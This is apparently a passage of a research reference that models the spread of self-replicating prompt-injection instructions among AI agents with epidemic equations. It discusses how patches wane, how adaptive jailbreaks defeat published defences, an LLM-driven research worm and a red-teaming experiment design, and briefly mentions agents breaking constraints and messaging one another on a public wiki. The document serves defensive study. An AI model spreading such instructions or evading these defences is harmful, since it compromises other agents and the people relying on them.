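| A protective instruction drops out of context | After a certain amount of text, until the next session restores it | Poorly |
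| An operator turns a control off | One agent at a time, unless a developer changes the default for everyone | Yes, if many operators decide independently |

If several causes end protection at constant rates, ω is the sum of those rates. Suppose operators replace each agent with an unpatched one every 90 days on average, and would otherwise turn the control off after 180 days on average. Then ω is 1/90 + 1/180 = 1/60 per day, and protection lasts 60 days on average (calculated for this reference).

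Variants are harder to represent. If attackers find a new variant that defeats the patch at random times, once every 60 days on average, a single agent's protection also lasts 60 days on average, and its history would look the same as if agents lost protection independently. But in a fleet of 1,000 protected agents, independent losses would leave about 17 unprotected on the first day, while with variants all 1,000 would lose protection on the same day, usually not the first.

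Agents can also lose protection during a session, because their software may cut or summarise older text, including the operator's warning. Suppose the warning lasts for the first four hours of each eight-hour session, and agents start their sessions at different times. Half the agents are then unprotected at any moment, so an instruction with an R0 of 3 has an effective reproduction number of 1.5 and spreads (calculated for this reference). Patching the agents again wouldn't help, because every session already starts with the warning. Where the operator stores the warning probably matters too, because it might have little effect outside the start-up file, like the instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested.

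### When a variant escapes

A patch made for one instruction may partly protect against another. Let σ, the cross-protection, be the share of a new variant's infections that the patch prevents in a protected agent, and let c be the coverage, the fraction of agents that have the patch. A fraction 1 − c of agents is fully susceptible, and the other c are susceptible at 1 − σ of the normal rate. Adding these gives 1 − σc, so the new variant spreads if

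R0 × (1 − σc) > 1

where R0 is the variant's own value in an unpatched population.

Suppose the original instruction has an R0 of 3, the patch stops it completely, and 80% of agents have the patch. The instruction's effective reproduction number is then 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, so it dies out. If the patch is only half as effective against a variant with the same R0, the variant's effective reproduction number is 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, so it spreads. Even 100% coverage would lower this only to 1.5. No level of coverage stops the variant unless σ, the patch's effectiveness against it, is above two thirds.

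An operator who counts infections without reading their text may not notice the variant at first. If 100 agents carry the original and one carries the variant, and agents take five days on average to clean, the total number of infected agents falls from 101 to about 41 in the first 16 days, so the patch would seem to be working. The total then rises, and by day 40 about 600 agents carry the variant and four carry the original.

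Patching can also favour a variant that would otherwise lose. With an R0 of 2 and the same σ of one half, a variant spreads more slowly than the original among unpatched agents, but faster once coverage passes 50%. (All the figures in this example were calculated for this reference, for a large deployment.)

If all the agents run one model, σ can be either 0 or 1 for all of them, just as susceptibility can. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the patch stops the next variant completely and a 10% chance that it does nothing. With full coverage, the average σ of 0.9 reduces an R0 of 3 to 0.3, which looks safe, but the true value is either 0 or 3.

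### Training against GPT-Red

The clearest before-and-after figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July. An early version of the automated attacker found a class of direct injections that succeeded at least about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the R0 of a self-replicating instruction fell in the same proportion, training could reduce an R0 of 9 to about 0.95 (calculated for this reference).

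The finished GPT-Red could break almost every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers, though it hadn't trained on those scenarios. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI also used GPT-Red to track progress, both on attacks like those in training and on less familiar ones.

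The protection carried over to new settings, since the 0.05% failure rate on direct injections mentioned earlier comes from environments that OpenAI had held out of training. But the attacker in those environments was still GPT-Red, so the figure is weaker evidence of protection against new attackers. On several of OpenAI's benchmarks for indirect injections, the kind that spread between agents, Sol resisted more than 97% of attacks. As OpenAI scaled up the training, it also kept finding new threats that could break existing models.

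These results measure how strong the protection was when GPT-5.6 came out. Measuring how long it lasts would require attacking the same model again months later.

OpenAI may replace its patches too quickly for anyone to measure how long each one protects. In December 2025, the company described a continuous loop for its Atlas browser agent, in which an automated attacker searches for new injections and OpenAI trains an updated model against them. It had already sent one such model to all Atlas users. The company expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

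With a loop like this, waning depends on who finds a variant first. Suppose outside attackers would take 60 days on average to find a particular variant and OpenAI's attacker would take 20, and each search's daily chance of success stays constant. The outsiders would find it first a quarter of the time (calculated for this reference, assuming that OpenAI can fix what it finds immediately). So ω depends partly on how much computing power the defender uses, and a value measured this year could be wrong next year.

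### A warning against self-replication

The warning paragraph that cut infection to almost zero in *Mind Viruses* has been tested harder than most defences. It tells an agent to be wary of ideas that try to spread themselves, and not to comply with a request to do something and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote it in a single attempt, then tried to develop new instructions that would defeat it. They gave the model that generated these instructions full transcripts of the failures, so that it could adapt new versions to the warning.

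Over 15 generations, none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first protected agent. In a few cases, the agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the instruction on. The best candidate infected one protected agent about 5% of the time. Even if it had kept that rate at later hops, each infected agent would have had to meet more than 20 others for the candidate to spread.

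The researchers have a plausible explanation for this. Every instruction they could get to spread contained an explicit and prominent request to copy it, and the warning targets that request rather than any particular wording. In the escape condition, σ is high because the variants all share the feature the patch targets.

But they tested only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with four kinds of action instruction and one search method. They don't rule out that a more sophisticated attack could get an agent to ignore the warning. If 1% of candidates could defeat it, 150 independent tries would all fail about 22% of the time (calculated for this reference), and the candidates in the test weren't independent, because each generation built on the last. The agents had only ten turns per meeting, too few to show whether the warning still works late in a long session.

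Protected agents often did more than refuse. In many meetings they persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own start-up file, which cured it. To include this in the model, let κ be the number of cures per day that an infected agent would receive if every other agent were protected. With a fraction c protected, the infection declines if

β(1 − c) < γ + κc

which means that c must be above (β − γ)/(β + κ). With β at 0.6 and γ at 0.2 per day, stopping the infection requires 67% coverage if protected agents only refuse. If κ is 0.3, 44% is enough (calculated for this reference). The paper doesn't report how often cures happened, so κ is a guess.

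### Defences against attackers who adapt

Other defences have done much worse when attackers could adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

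A standard set of old attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that work by changing the prompt, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. If unprotected agents always follow an instruction and its R0 is 5, a modeller who assumes every agent has one of these defences would get an effective reproduction number of 0.05 from the 1% figure. The 95% figure gives 4.75, almost as high as with no defence (calculated for this reference).

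These tests assumed attackers with a lot of computing power, and one part was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The results are therefore close to a worst case, and they don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need to do the same.

The contrast with the *Mind Viruses* warning has two possible explanations. The attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* were much stronger, so the warning might also fail against them. But their attacks only had to work on their immediate target, whereas a self-replicating instruction must also get each new agent to pass it on. That extra requirement gives a defence something to detect. An operator could reasonably use the warning, since it costs almost nothing, without assuming in a forecast that its protection will last.

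### Protection over nine months

In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues came closest to measuring a waning curve. They trained a detector, a separate model that flags jailbreaks before they reach a chatbot, on attacks from one month of 2023, then tested it, unchanged, on attacks from the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The detector stayed the same while old jailbreaks fell out of use and others became popular. Many variants arriving one after another can therefore make protection appear to fade gradually, even though each variant causes a sudden loss.

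Detection fell from 99.8% to 94.5% in nine months. At that constant rate ω, protection would last about 14 years on average (calculated for this reference). That estimate would be seriously misleading if the misses were concentrated in a few texts, because an attacker who had one of those texts would get past the detector every time, and one working text is enough for a worm to spread.

When the researchers retrained the detector every week, using its own judgments as labels, most of the loss disappeared. At a stricter setting, where the detector raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages, the miss rate over the whole period was 0.3% with weekly retraining and about 4% without it. Retraining worked because the attacks changed slowly, and the researchers expect it to fail against a completely new kind of attack.

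The decline may be faster today. The researchers assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it, and automated attackers like GPT-Red didn't exist in 2023. They also reconstructed most of the data by sampling from 76 jailbreaks on a public website according to how many votes each had at the time.

### What happens when the model changes

Vendors replace models every few months, which might renew protection or undo it. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models of the same family. But several other studies found that success rates sometimes rise again.

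*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) developed attacks against each of four generations of Google's open Gemma models, then replayed them on the other three.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks developed against that model | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 in all three runs, though three runs are too few for a firm conclusion. Replayed attacks succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A vendor that tested Gemma 4 only with attacks developed against Gemma 3 would have measured a success rate of 2.4%, about a fifth of the rate for new attacks.

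Much of the apparent protection in the low replay rates probably comes from attacks being fitted to the model they were developed against, rather than from Google patching old weaknesses. Attacks developed against later generations also did badly on Gemma 1, succeeding 4.7% to 7.9% of the time, and Google couldn't have patched Gemma 1 against attacks that didn't exist yet. An attacker can undo this kind of protection by refitting the attacks to the new model. *REPRO* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It reports that attacks found on an early Grok model often worked on later ones with minimal changes, although it didn't measure how often.

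Protection can also disappear in a minor update. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. On the two types of attack that all three faced, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the rise between the two Fable models came from attacks that use a single prepared message, whose success rate went from 0.4% to 7.6%. If a self-replicating instruction succeeded at these single-message rates and each infected agent reached 50 others, the update would raise R0 from 0.2 to 3.8 (calculated for this reference). The tests on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacker model, which may explain part of the rise.

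A newer model can also be less safe than an older one, even when nobody is attacking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families. The newer model broke its constraints more often in four families and less often in five.

An update may also change which prompts a model is vulnerable to without changing its average vulnerability. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers trained the same underlying model on two different sets of safety data and compared which prompts each version was vulnerable to. The two versions were vulnerable to mostly the same prompts among 1,212 jailbreaks written by people (a correlation of 0.82), but much less so among 2,000 prompts from another collection (0.39). After an update, σ may therefore be different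 for each kind of attack. Operators who fine-tune a model face a similar problem, since *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes that even harmless training data can weaken safety training unevenly.

### The worm that adapts to each machine

Patching particular flaws protects least against malware that can find others. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a research worm that uses a language model to look for a way into each machine it meets. It breaks into computers and doesn't rely on prompt injection. Patching stopped earlier worms because they carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, but this one works out a new attack for each target and tries something else if that fails.

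The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about 62%. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its language model's training ended. A vendor that announces a fix may therefore protect the machines that install it but expose the rest.

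A simple calculation made for this reference shows why a single patch does so little here. Suppose a machine has four weaknesses and the worm has an independent 50% chance of exploiting each. It gets in 94% of the time. Fixing one weakness lowers this to 87.5%, so σ is only about 0.07, and an R0 of 3 becomes 2.8. Fixing three lowers R0 to 1.6. Only fixing all four brings it below 1.

The test network was easier to attack than many real ones because the researchers had put known vulnerabilities on its machines. The worm identified about 31 vulnerabilities among the 33 machines, or roughly one each, so fixing a single flaw might often have been enough to protect a machine there. But if the worm stopped looking once it had found a way in, the machines could have had other flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that operators can still block the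 worm's paths by patching, dividing up the network, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords. David Lie, a computer security professor who wasn't directly involved in the research, told Scientific American that AI can help fix such weaknesses as well as find them (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

The prompt injection equivalent would be a self-replicating instruction that rewrote itself for every agent. Patching agents against individual texts would hardly slow it. Defences that don't depend on the wording, such as removing an agent's ability to send messages, would work as well as before.

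### The shape of waning

A forecast needs more than a correct average duration of protection. *The shape of waning vaccinal immunity* (Northrup, Boots and Saad-Roy, 2025, PLOS Complex Systems) models people who pass through a series of stages after vaccination, each with its own susceptibility. The infection can invade if R0 multiplied by the population's average susceptibility is above 1. If every vaccinated person has the same susceptibility, 1 − σ, this reduces to the escape condition given earlier.

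The study kept the vaccination rate and the time until immunity had fully waned the same, and varied only how immunity declined in between. When most of the loss came late, the population could resist an infection with an R0 more than four times as high as when most of it came early. This is partly because late waning gives more protection in total. But even with equal total protection, a steady decline left the population more susceptible than a late drop.

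The same thing happens with agents. The table below shows the highest R0 at which patching still prevents an outbreak (calculated for this reference). Each patch gives protection equivalent to 30 days of full protection in total, and operators patch every agent again either exactly every 30 days or at intervals that average 30 days.

| How protection is lost | Patched at random times, every 30 days on average | Patched exactly every 30 days |
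|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate, as in SIRS | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Steadily over 60 days | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| All at once after 30 days | 2.7 | No limit |

An instruction with an R0 of 3 would spread despite patching every 30 days if protection were lost at a constant rate, but not if it declined steadily. The table is for operators who can't tell which agents have lost protection and so patch all of them. If they could patch only the unprotected ones, a constant rate would require the fewest patches, which fits El Khalifi and Britton's finding that gradual fading increases the amount of vaccine needed.

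### The data that would give ω

No published study seems to have measured how the protection from a patch to an AI agent wanes over time. Piet and colleagues came closest, but they tracked a detector rather than agents, and their attackers weren't trying to evade it. Most other studies compare models at one or two points in time, which can hide a temporary decline. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found this for the security of code that models write. In three model families, comparing only the first and newest versions showed an improvement but missed a decline in between.

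Researchers would need the kind of record that exists for conventional software. *Aftershock* (2026) followed 201 combinations of a known flaw and a version of the Android kernel, the core of the phone's operating system. The share still unpatched was 39% after 30 days, 25% after 60, 8.5% after 90 and zero after 180. Of those still unpatched at the start of each month, about 61% got the fix in the first month, 35% in the second and 67% in the third (calculated for this reference). One constant rate doesn't fit these figures well, and the median of 21.5 days alone could not have shown that. These are times until protection begins, but researchers could make the same table for times until it ends.

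For AI agents, researchers would need to patch a group of agents on a known date, leave a similar group unpatched, and attack both at regular intervals. Each round should include the original instruction, edited versions of it and new attacks developed with a fixed budget. Without the unpatched group, improvements in the attacks would look like a weakening of the patch. For each agent that loses protection, the researchers should record which of the five causes was responsible. Agents that are still protected when the study ends have to stay in the analysis, since leaving them out would make protection look shorter than it is.

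Testing the edited versions would give an estimate of σ. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which a developer makes many variations of a jailbreak that testers have found and gives each to a different tester, to see how well the patching process handles them. If a variant succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts on unpatched agents and 12 of 100 on patched ones, σ would be 0.7. But with so few attempts, the 95% range is about 0.46 to 0.83. If R0 is 3 and every agent is patched, the variant can spread only if σ is below 0.67, which is within that range, so the test wouldn't show whether it could (calculated for this reference).

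Durations are harder to estimate, because thousands of agents that share one hosted model lose their protection together and count as a single observation. Suppose a vendor tracked ten patches and attackers defeated all of them, after an average of 30 days. If patches fail at a constant rate, the true average could be anywhere from about 18 to 63 days. For an R0 of 3, the longest mean time to patch that still ends the infection would then be between 9 and 31 days (also calculated for this reference). Tracking ten more patches would narrow that range, but by then both the vendor's models and the attackers would probably have changed.

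## How epidemic forecasts have fared against real spread

A modeller can fit an epidemic curve to an outbreak after it has happened, fit it to the start and predict the rest, or publish it before the outbreak begins, using parameters measured elsewhere. An operator preparing for self-replicating instructions needs a forecast before the outbreak, or at least early in it. Most published successes with computer worms are fits made afterwards. Worms are still the closest test with real data, because they spread through very large populations and researchers could follow some of them almost hour by hour.

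### Early computer viruses

In 1991, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied an SIS model to computer viruses, which then spread mainly on shared disks. People swapped disks with colleagues more than with strangers, so Kephart and White modeled the computers as nodes in networks, including a random network, a grid and a tree-like hierarchy.

*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) reports that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in actual incidents in a large sample of PCs, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Those that did spread grew more slowly than exponentially, which the researchers explained by local exchange of software. On a grid, for example, an infected patch grows only at its edge, so the number of infected machines rises roughly with the square of time. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*,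 concluded that viruses were far less common than many people had claimed. A threshold and a realistic contact network explained the data better than unlimited exponential growth, although this explanation came after the data.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected server tried random internet addresses, so even mixing, which is usually a crude assumption, was close to the truth. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread on 19 July with one equation:

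da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here, a is the fraction of vulnerable servers infected, and K is the number of others that each infected server infects per hour at the start. This is the SIS equation with no cleanup, and it gives the S-shaped logistic curve. With K set to 1.8, the curve roughly matched the hourly number of attacks recorded at one site.

The model also helped to explain why Code Red suddenly began to spread much faster. An earlier version had a faulty random number generator, so every copy tried the same addresses and the worm spread only linearly. When the spread accelerated, people suspected a new version, and the mathematical analysis supported this before anyone had disassembled the new code.

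The equation would have been much less useful to a forecaster early that day. While few servers are infected, 1 − a is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. Early data can then be used to estimate K but give very little information about where growth will stop, because an outbreak among 100,000 servers at first looks the same as one among 10 million. Counting servers wouldn't have given the limit either. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) cites a survey that found about 6 million servers running the targeted software, but Code Red infected only about 359,000 machines that day, partly because it worked on Windows 2000 but not on Windows NT.

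Even the growth rate, K, was uncertain. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red a doubling time of 37 minutes, whereas a K of 1.8 per hour implies 23 minutes. Over six hours of exponential growth, a 37-minute doubling time produces an 850-fold increase and a 23-minute one produces a 49,000-fold increase (calculated for this report).

### The two-factor model

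The logistic fit implies that about 98% of vulnerable servers were infected by 19:00 UTC (again calculated for this reference). A logistic curve never declines, but attacks declined from 20:00 until midnight, when the worm stopped spreading by design.

Zou and colleagues added two factors to explain the decline. One was human countermeasures. More than 150,000 of the roughly 350,000 infected machines had gone quiet before midnight, as people patched, restarted or disconnected them, or filtered their traffic. The other was congestion, since the flood of attacks overloaded some routers and probably slowed the worm down. In terms of fractions, with j for the share of machines ever infected, their model is

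ds/dt = −β(t)si − μsj

di/dt = β(t)si − γi

β(t) = β₀(1 − i)^η

The patch rate here is μj, where j counts every machine that has ever been infected. The rate therefore rises as more people hear about the worm and can't fall, whereas in the earlier model of reactive patching it fell again as infections became rare. The third equation represents congestion. Zou and colleagues set η to 3, so when 30% of machines are infected, each spreads the worm at about a third of the initial rate.

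This model reproduced the decline and estimated that about 60% of vulnerable servers had been infected by 19:00. Both models fitted the rise of the outbreak, but their estimates of the share of vulnerable servers left differed by almost 40 percentage points.

Zou and colleagues wrote that a traditional epidemic model will "always overestimate" a worm's spread and damage. "Always" is too strong for AI agents, because the SIR model underestimated the largest outbreaks in the simulated offices of *Share-Borne AI Virus*. But overestimation makes sense when people respond during the outbreak and the model leaves out their response.

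Zou and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match the Code Red data, so the better fit is not evidence of better forecasting. They say that forecasting would require a way to determine these parameters beforehand. A good match was fairly easy to get because the model had several adjustable values and the data had one smooth rise and fall. Part of the evening decline might also be due to machines being switched off at night, which Staniford and colleagues say their own model ignored.

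### The August restart

Code Red started spreading again on 1 August with the same code, but K had dropped from 1.8 to about 0.7. A forecaster who reused the July value would have expected a hundredfold increase to take about two and a half hours, but at the August value it would take about six and a half (calculated for this reference).

Staniford and colleagues attributed the drop to patching. If infected servers tried addresses at the same rate as before, a K of 0.7 means that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. The equation would therefore have worked in August if somebody had known the share of patched servers in advance, but the researchers estimated that share from the outbreak. Microsoft had counted over a million downloads of the patch by then, but that count doesn't measure how many vulnerable servers had it.

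Informal predictions were worse. In a mailing-list post of 7 August, *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, Roessler (2001) objected to claims then circulating about the worm, including one that the number of infected computers could double when it was already close to saturation. The logistic equation rules that out, since an outbreak that has reached 90% of vulnerable machines can grow by at most another ninth. So even a simple model that can't forecast well can be used to reject impossible forecasts.

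No epidemic model could have predicted the stop and restart, because the worm's author had written the dates into the code. Zou and colleagues note that people could learn the dates only by reading the code. An instruction that tells agents to wait until a certain date would cause the same problem.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003 and infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

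The logistic curve fitted extremely well until the attack rate abruptly levelled off. The Slammer worm sent attacks as fast as each machine's internet connection allowed, so its copies soon had to compete for bandwidth, which the logistic equation assumes never happens. Early on, each infected machine made about 4,000 attacks per second on average. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million per second (calculated for this report), but the total levelled off after about three minutes at a little over 55 million.

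Agents might run into similar limits, such as quotas on how often they can call a hosted model. A forecast would miss such a limit if it was based on a trial too small to reach it.

Early forecasts of a fast outbreak also have little practical value, because little time is left once the curve starts to bend. The last column gives times calculated for this report from the published growth rates, assuming a logistic curve.

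| Outbreak | Doubling time at the start | Time from 10% to 90% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 23 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 59 minutes | 6.3 hours |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 54 seconds |

Many sites began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour. This reduced the load on the network but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Only patches installed beforehand can limit infections in an outbreak this fast.

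Slammer confirmed one earlier prediction. Staniford and colleagues had argued in 2002 that a worm could attack at a rate proportional to its bandwidth, and that well-designed worms could infect most vulnerable machines within minutes. They didn't predict when such a worm would appear or which software it would attack.

### Worms that outlive their patches

In all these outbreaks, a patch already existed. Slammer appeared months after Microsoft had fixed the flaw that the worm used. Conficker, a Windows worm from late 2008, is probably the best-known case of long persistence. It was still infecting machines years after Microsoft had released a patch.

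Code Red persisted too, and its spread resembled a mixture of SIS and SIR. Restarting an infected server removed the worm but left the server susceptible, and only a patch gave lasting protection. A few machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive between its active periods, so it returned every month. Staniford and colleagues couldn't explain why it was stronger each time, though newly installed, unpatched servers are one possible reason. A curve fitted to data from 19 July could not have predicted this growth.

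Two of the researchers' data sets came from a laboratory that recorded Code Red attacks from 139,000 machines over several months, and attacks from 125,000 machines with Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw. About 20,000 machines attacked the laboratory with two different worms. Some owners evidently left their machines exposed for a long time, which a single average patch rate would hide.

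### The search of Moltbook

For AI agents, the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network where agents post and reply. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of posts up to 18 March 2026 for self-replicating instructions. They first removed a large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts. A keyword filter narrowed these to about 35,000, and a language model classified about 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The researchers then looked for copies by searching for shared links or unusual names, repeated strings of ten words, and posts with similar meanings.

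Several groups of posts initially resembled outbreaks. The most prominent group promoted a forum and asked readers to repeat the invitation. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of these posts, at such regular intervals that one person probably controlled them all. Some other agents repeated the invitation, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, so the instruction had spread at most one hop from those accounts.

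If R0 is the average number of further posts that each post leads to, the earlier formula for outbreaks below the threshold gives 1/(1 − R0) posts for each planted one, so the share written by other agents equals R0. Since the seven accounts wrote most of the posts, R0 must have been well below one half (calculated for this reference). Anyone who fitted a growth curve to the total number of posts would have mistaken the accounts' activity for contagion, as with the agents that OpenAI kept launching in July.

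In one less clear case, posts about a mock religion for agents continued briefly after the main account slowed down. But the religion was also popular with people, who may have told their agents about it. It had an installation command that replaced an agent's start-up file, though fewer than ten posts containing the command came from agents other than the main one.

### Why the instructions died out

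Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled their simulated social network on Moltbook. As described earlier, no instruction in that network reached a second agent without help from conventional malware. They first let six agents write posts and comments to fill the site with realistic material. In the first phase of each test, a clean agent browsed the site with the malicious post at the top. If the agent stored the instruction, the researchers began the second phase by wiping its context and moving the site's clock forward two hours. They then checked whether the agent wrote an infectious post of its own.

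The instruction therefore had to remain intact in both the agent's files and a new post. Agents distrusted what they read on the site and often diluted the instruction with the philosophical themes common there. Even a harmless instruction failed to spread, so the agents' objection to harm can't fully explain the failure.

Papadopoulos and colleagues think that, overall, the instruction could spread more easily in the replica than on Moltbook. The malicious post was always at the top, which made spread easier. But agents often recognised the same few names when they returned and might have seen little point in telling them again, which may have made spread harder.

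If the 400 Moltbook authors made independent attempts and the search would have found any success, the true success rate of such attempts was probably below 0.75% (a rough 95% upper limit calculated for this reference). Both assumptions are doubtful. The filter looked for explicit wording, so it could have missed an instruction that agents reworded as they passed it on, and posts don't show what agents stored in memory or sent privately.

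The limit also applies only to the attempts people made, and they may not have tried very hard. Any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so, as Papadopoulos and colleagues point out, flooding the site with automated posts might be easier than writing one that copies itself. Self-replication would be more useful for attacking a company, where the agent with the right permissions may be several hops from the outside. The absence of outbreaks on a public forum in early 2026 is only weak evidence about what would happen inside a company.

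### Reports of outbreaks elsewhere

News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't seem to include any confirmed case of a self-replicating instruction spreading between deployed agents. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of one in real incidents, according to CBINEWS. An outbreak might still have gone unreported or been recorded only in a specialist incident database.

To confirm an outbreak, investigators would have to show that one agent took the instruction from material it read and sent it on, and that a second agent did the same with the copy. An injection that makes an assistant leak a file doesn't qualify, because it ends with that assistant. A malicious add-on that thousands of people download from one publisher doesn't qualify either, because the infected agents don't pass it on. The AI-driven worm from June 2026 is also excluded, because it breaks into computers rather than using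 prompt injection.

In the nearest real events, agents influenced one another without a planted instruction. One was the message board of July 2026. In another, OpenAI's agents left one another messages on a public wiki for German-speaking programmers, according to GeekPark's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story.

Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published in August 2026, describes a scenario for the first real outbreak in which an attacker collects targets and waits until enough people have AI reading their messages, around the end of 2026 or early 2027. That period isn't over yet. The scenario explains why an outbreak might come suddenly, but it gives no growth rate or final size to check. AgentWorm's projection gives a precise endemic level but no date or unit of time.

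Zou (2006) compared worm models to models of earthquakes and tornadoes, which are valuable for understanding the threat. Epidemic models have achieved about that much with worms. Researchers could directly test whether they would do better with AI agents.

### A fair test

The following experimental design is original to this report. Researchers would begin with small trials on isolated agents, using a harmless instruction that only creates a marker file. They would measure the chance of infection over several hops, how long agents stay infected, and how well a patch works. They would count contacts separately by observing a group of uninfected agents doing ordinary work. Then they would fix every parameter and publish a forecast before the larger experiment starts.

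The forecast should consist of ranges, because small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the true values are the earlier β of 0.6 and γ of 0.2 per day, and the researchers measure a 50% chance of infection in 100 trials. The 95% range is then about 40% to 60%, so β could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.72. The time for infections to grow tenfold ranges from 4.4 to 8.2 days. If protection lasts much longer than the first wave and nobody patches in advance, that wave peaks at

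1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

which gives 22% to 37% of agents. With 400 trials, the range for tenfold growth narrows to between 5.0 and 6.8 days. (All these figures were calculated for this reference, assuming the other rates are known exactly.)

The main experiment could use 1,000 agents running several models, with ten infected at the start. The researchers might patch half of the agents on day 5 and withdraw the patch on day 35, as a model update might do by accident. The forecasters would know these dates, so they would have to predict spread and reinfection but not a vendor's schedule.

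One run isn't enough, because worms with similar properties can spread at different rates by chance, as Rohloff and Basar note. Zou and colleagues found almost no variation between 100 simulated outbreaks, but they gave each early copy of the worm the same delay between attempts, which removed much of the randomness from the early growth. Twenty runs with different random seeds would show how much outbreaks among real agents vary.

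The epidemic forecast should also have to beat simple baselines. One is a logistic curve fitted to the first four days of each run, which has an advantage on timing because it uses data from the outbreak itself. But a logistic curve can't predict a second wave, so it would be too easy to beat on reinfection. A better baseline for reinfection is to assume that the large population will have the same percentage of reinfections as a pilot group of 30 agents.

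Each forecast would give an 80% range for the peak share of infected agents, the day of the peak and the number of agents reinfected after losing protection. A standard score for such a range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better, so a narrow range beats a wide one unless it misses the result by too much. Suppose the epidemic model predicts a peak of 25% to 35% and a rival forecast predicts 10% to 60%. If the peak is 38%, the model scores 40 and the rival 50. If the peak is 40%, the model scores 60 and the rival still scores 50.

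The researchers could score three versions of the epidemic model: the one they published before the run, one updated with the first four days of data, and one fitted after the run. If only the last does well, the model will have fitted the spread afterward, as it did with Code Red, without predicting it.

In a second set of runs, a red team should be free to rewrite the instruction after the patch arrives. The forecasters would know the patch dates as before, but not whether or when a new version would get past the patch. If the forecasts were good in the first set and poor in the second, the difference would measure how much of the error comes from attackers adapting.
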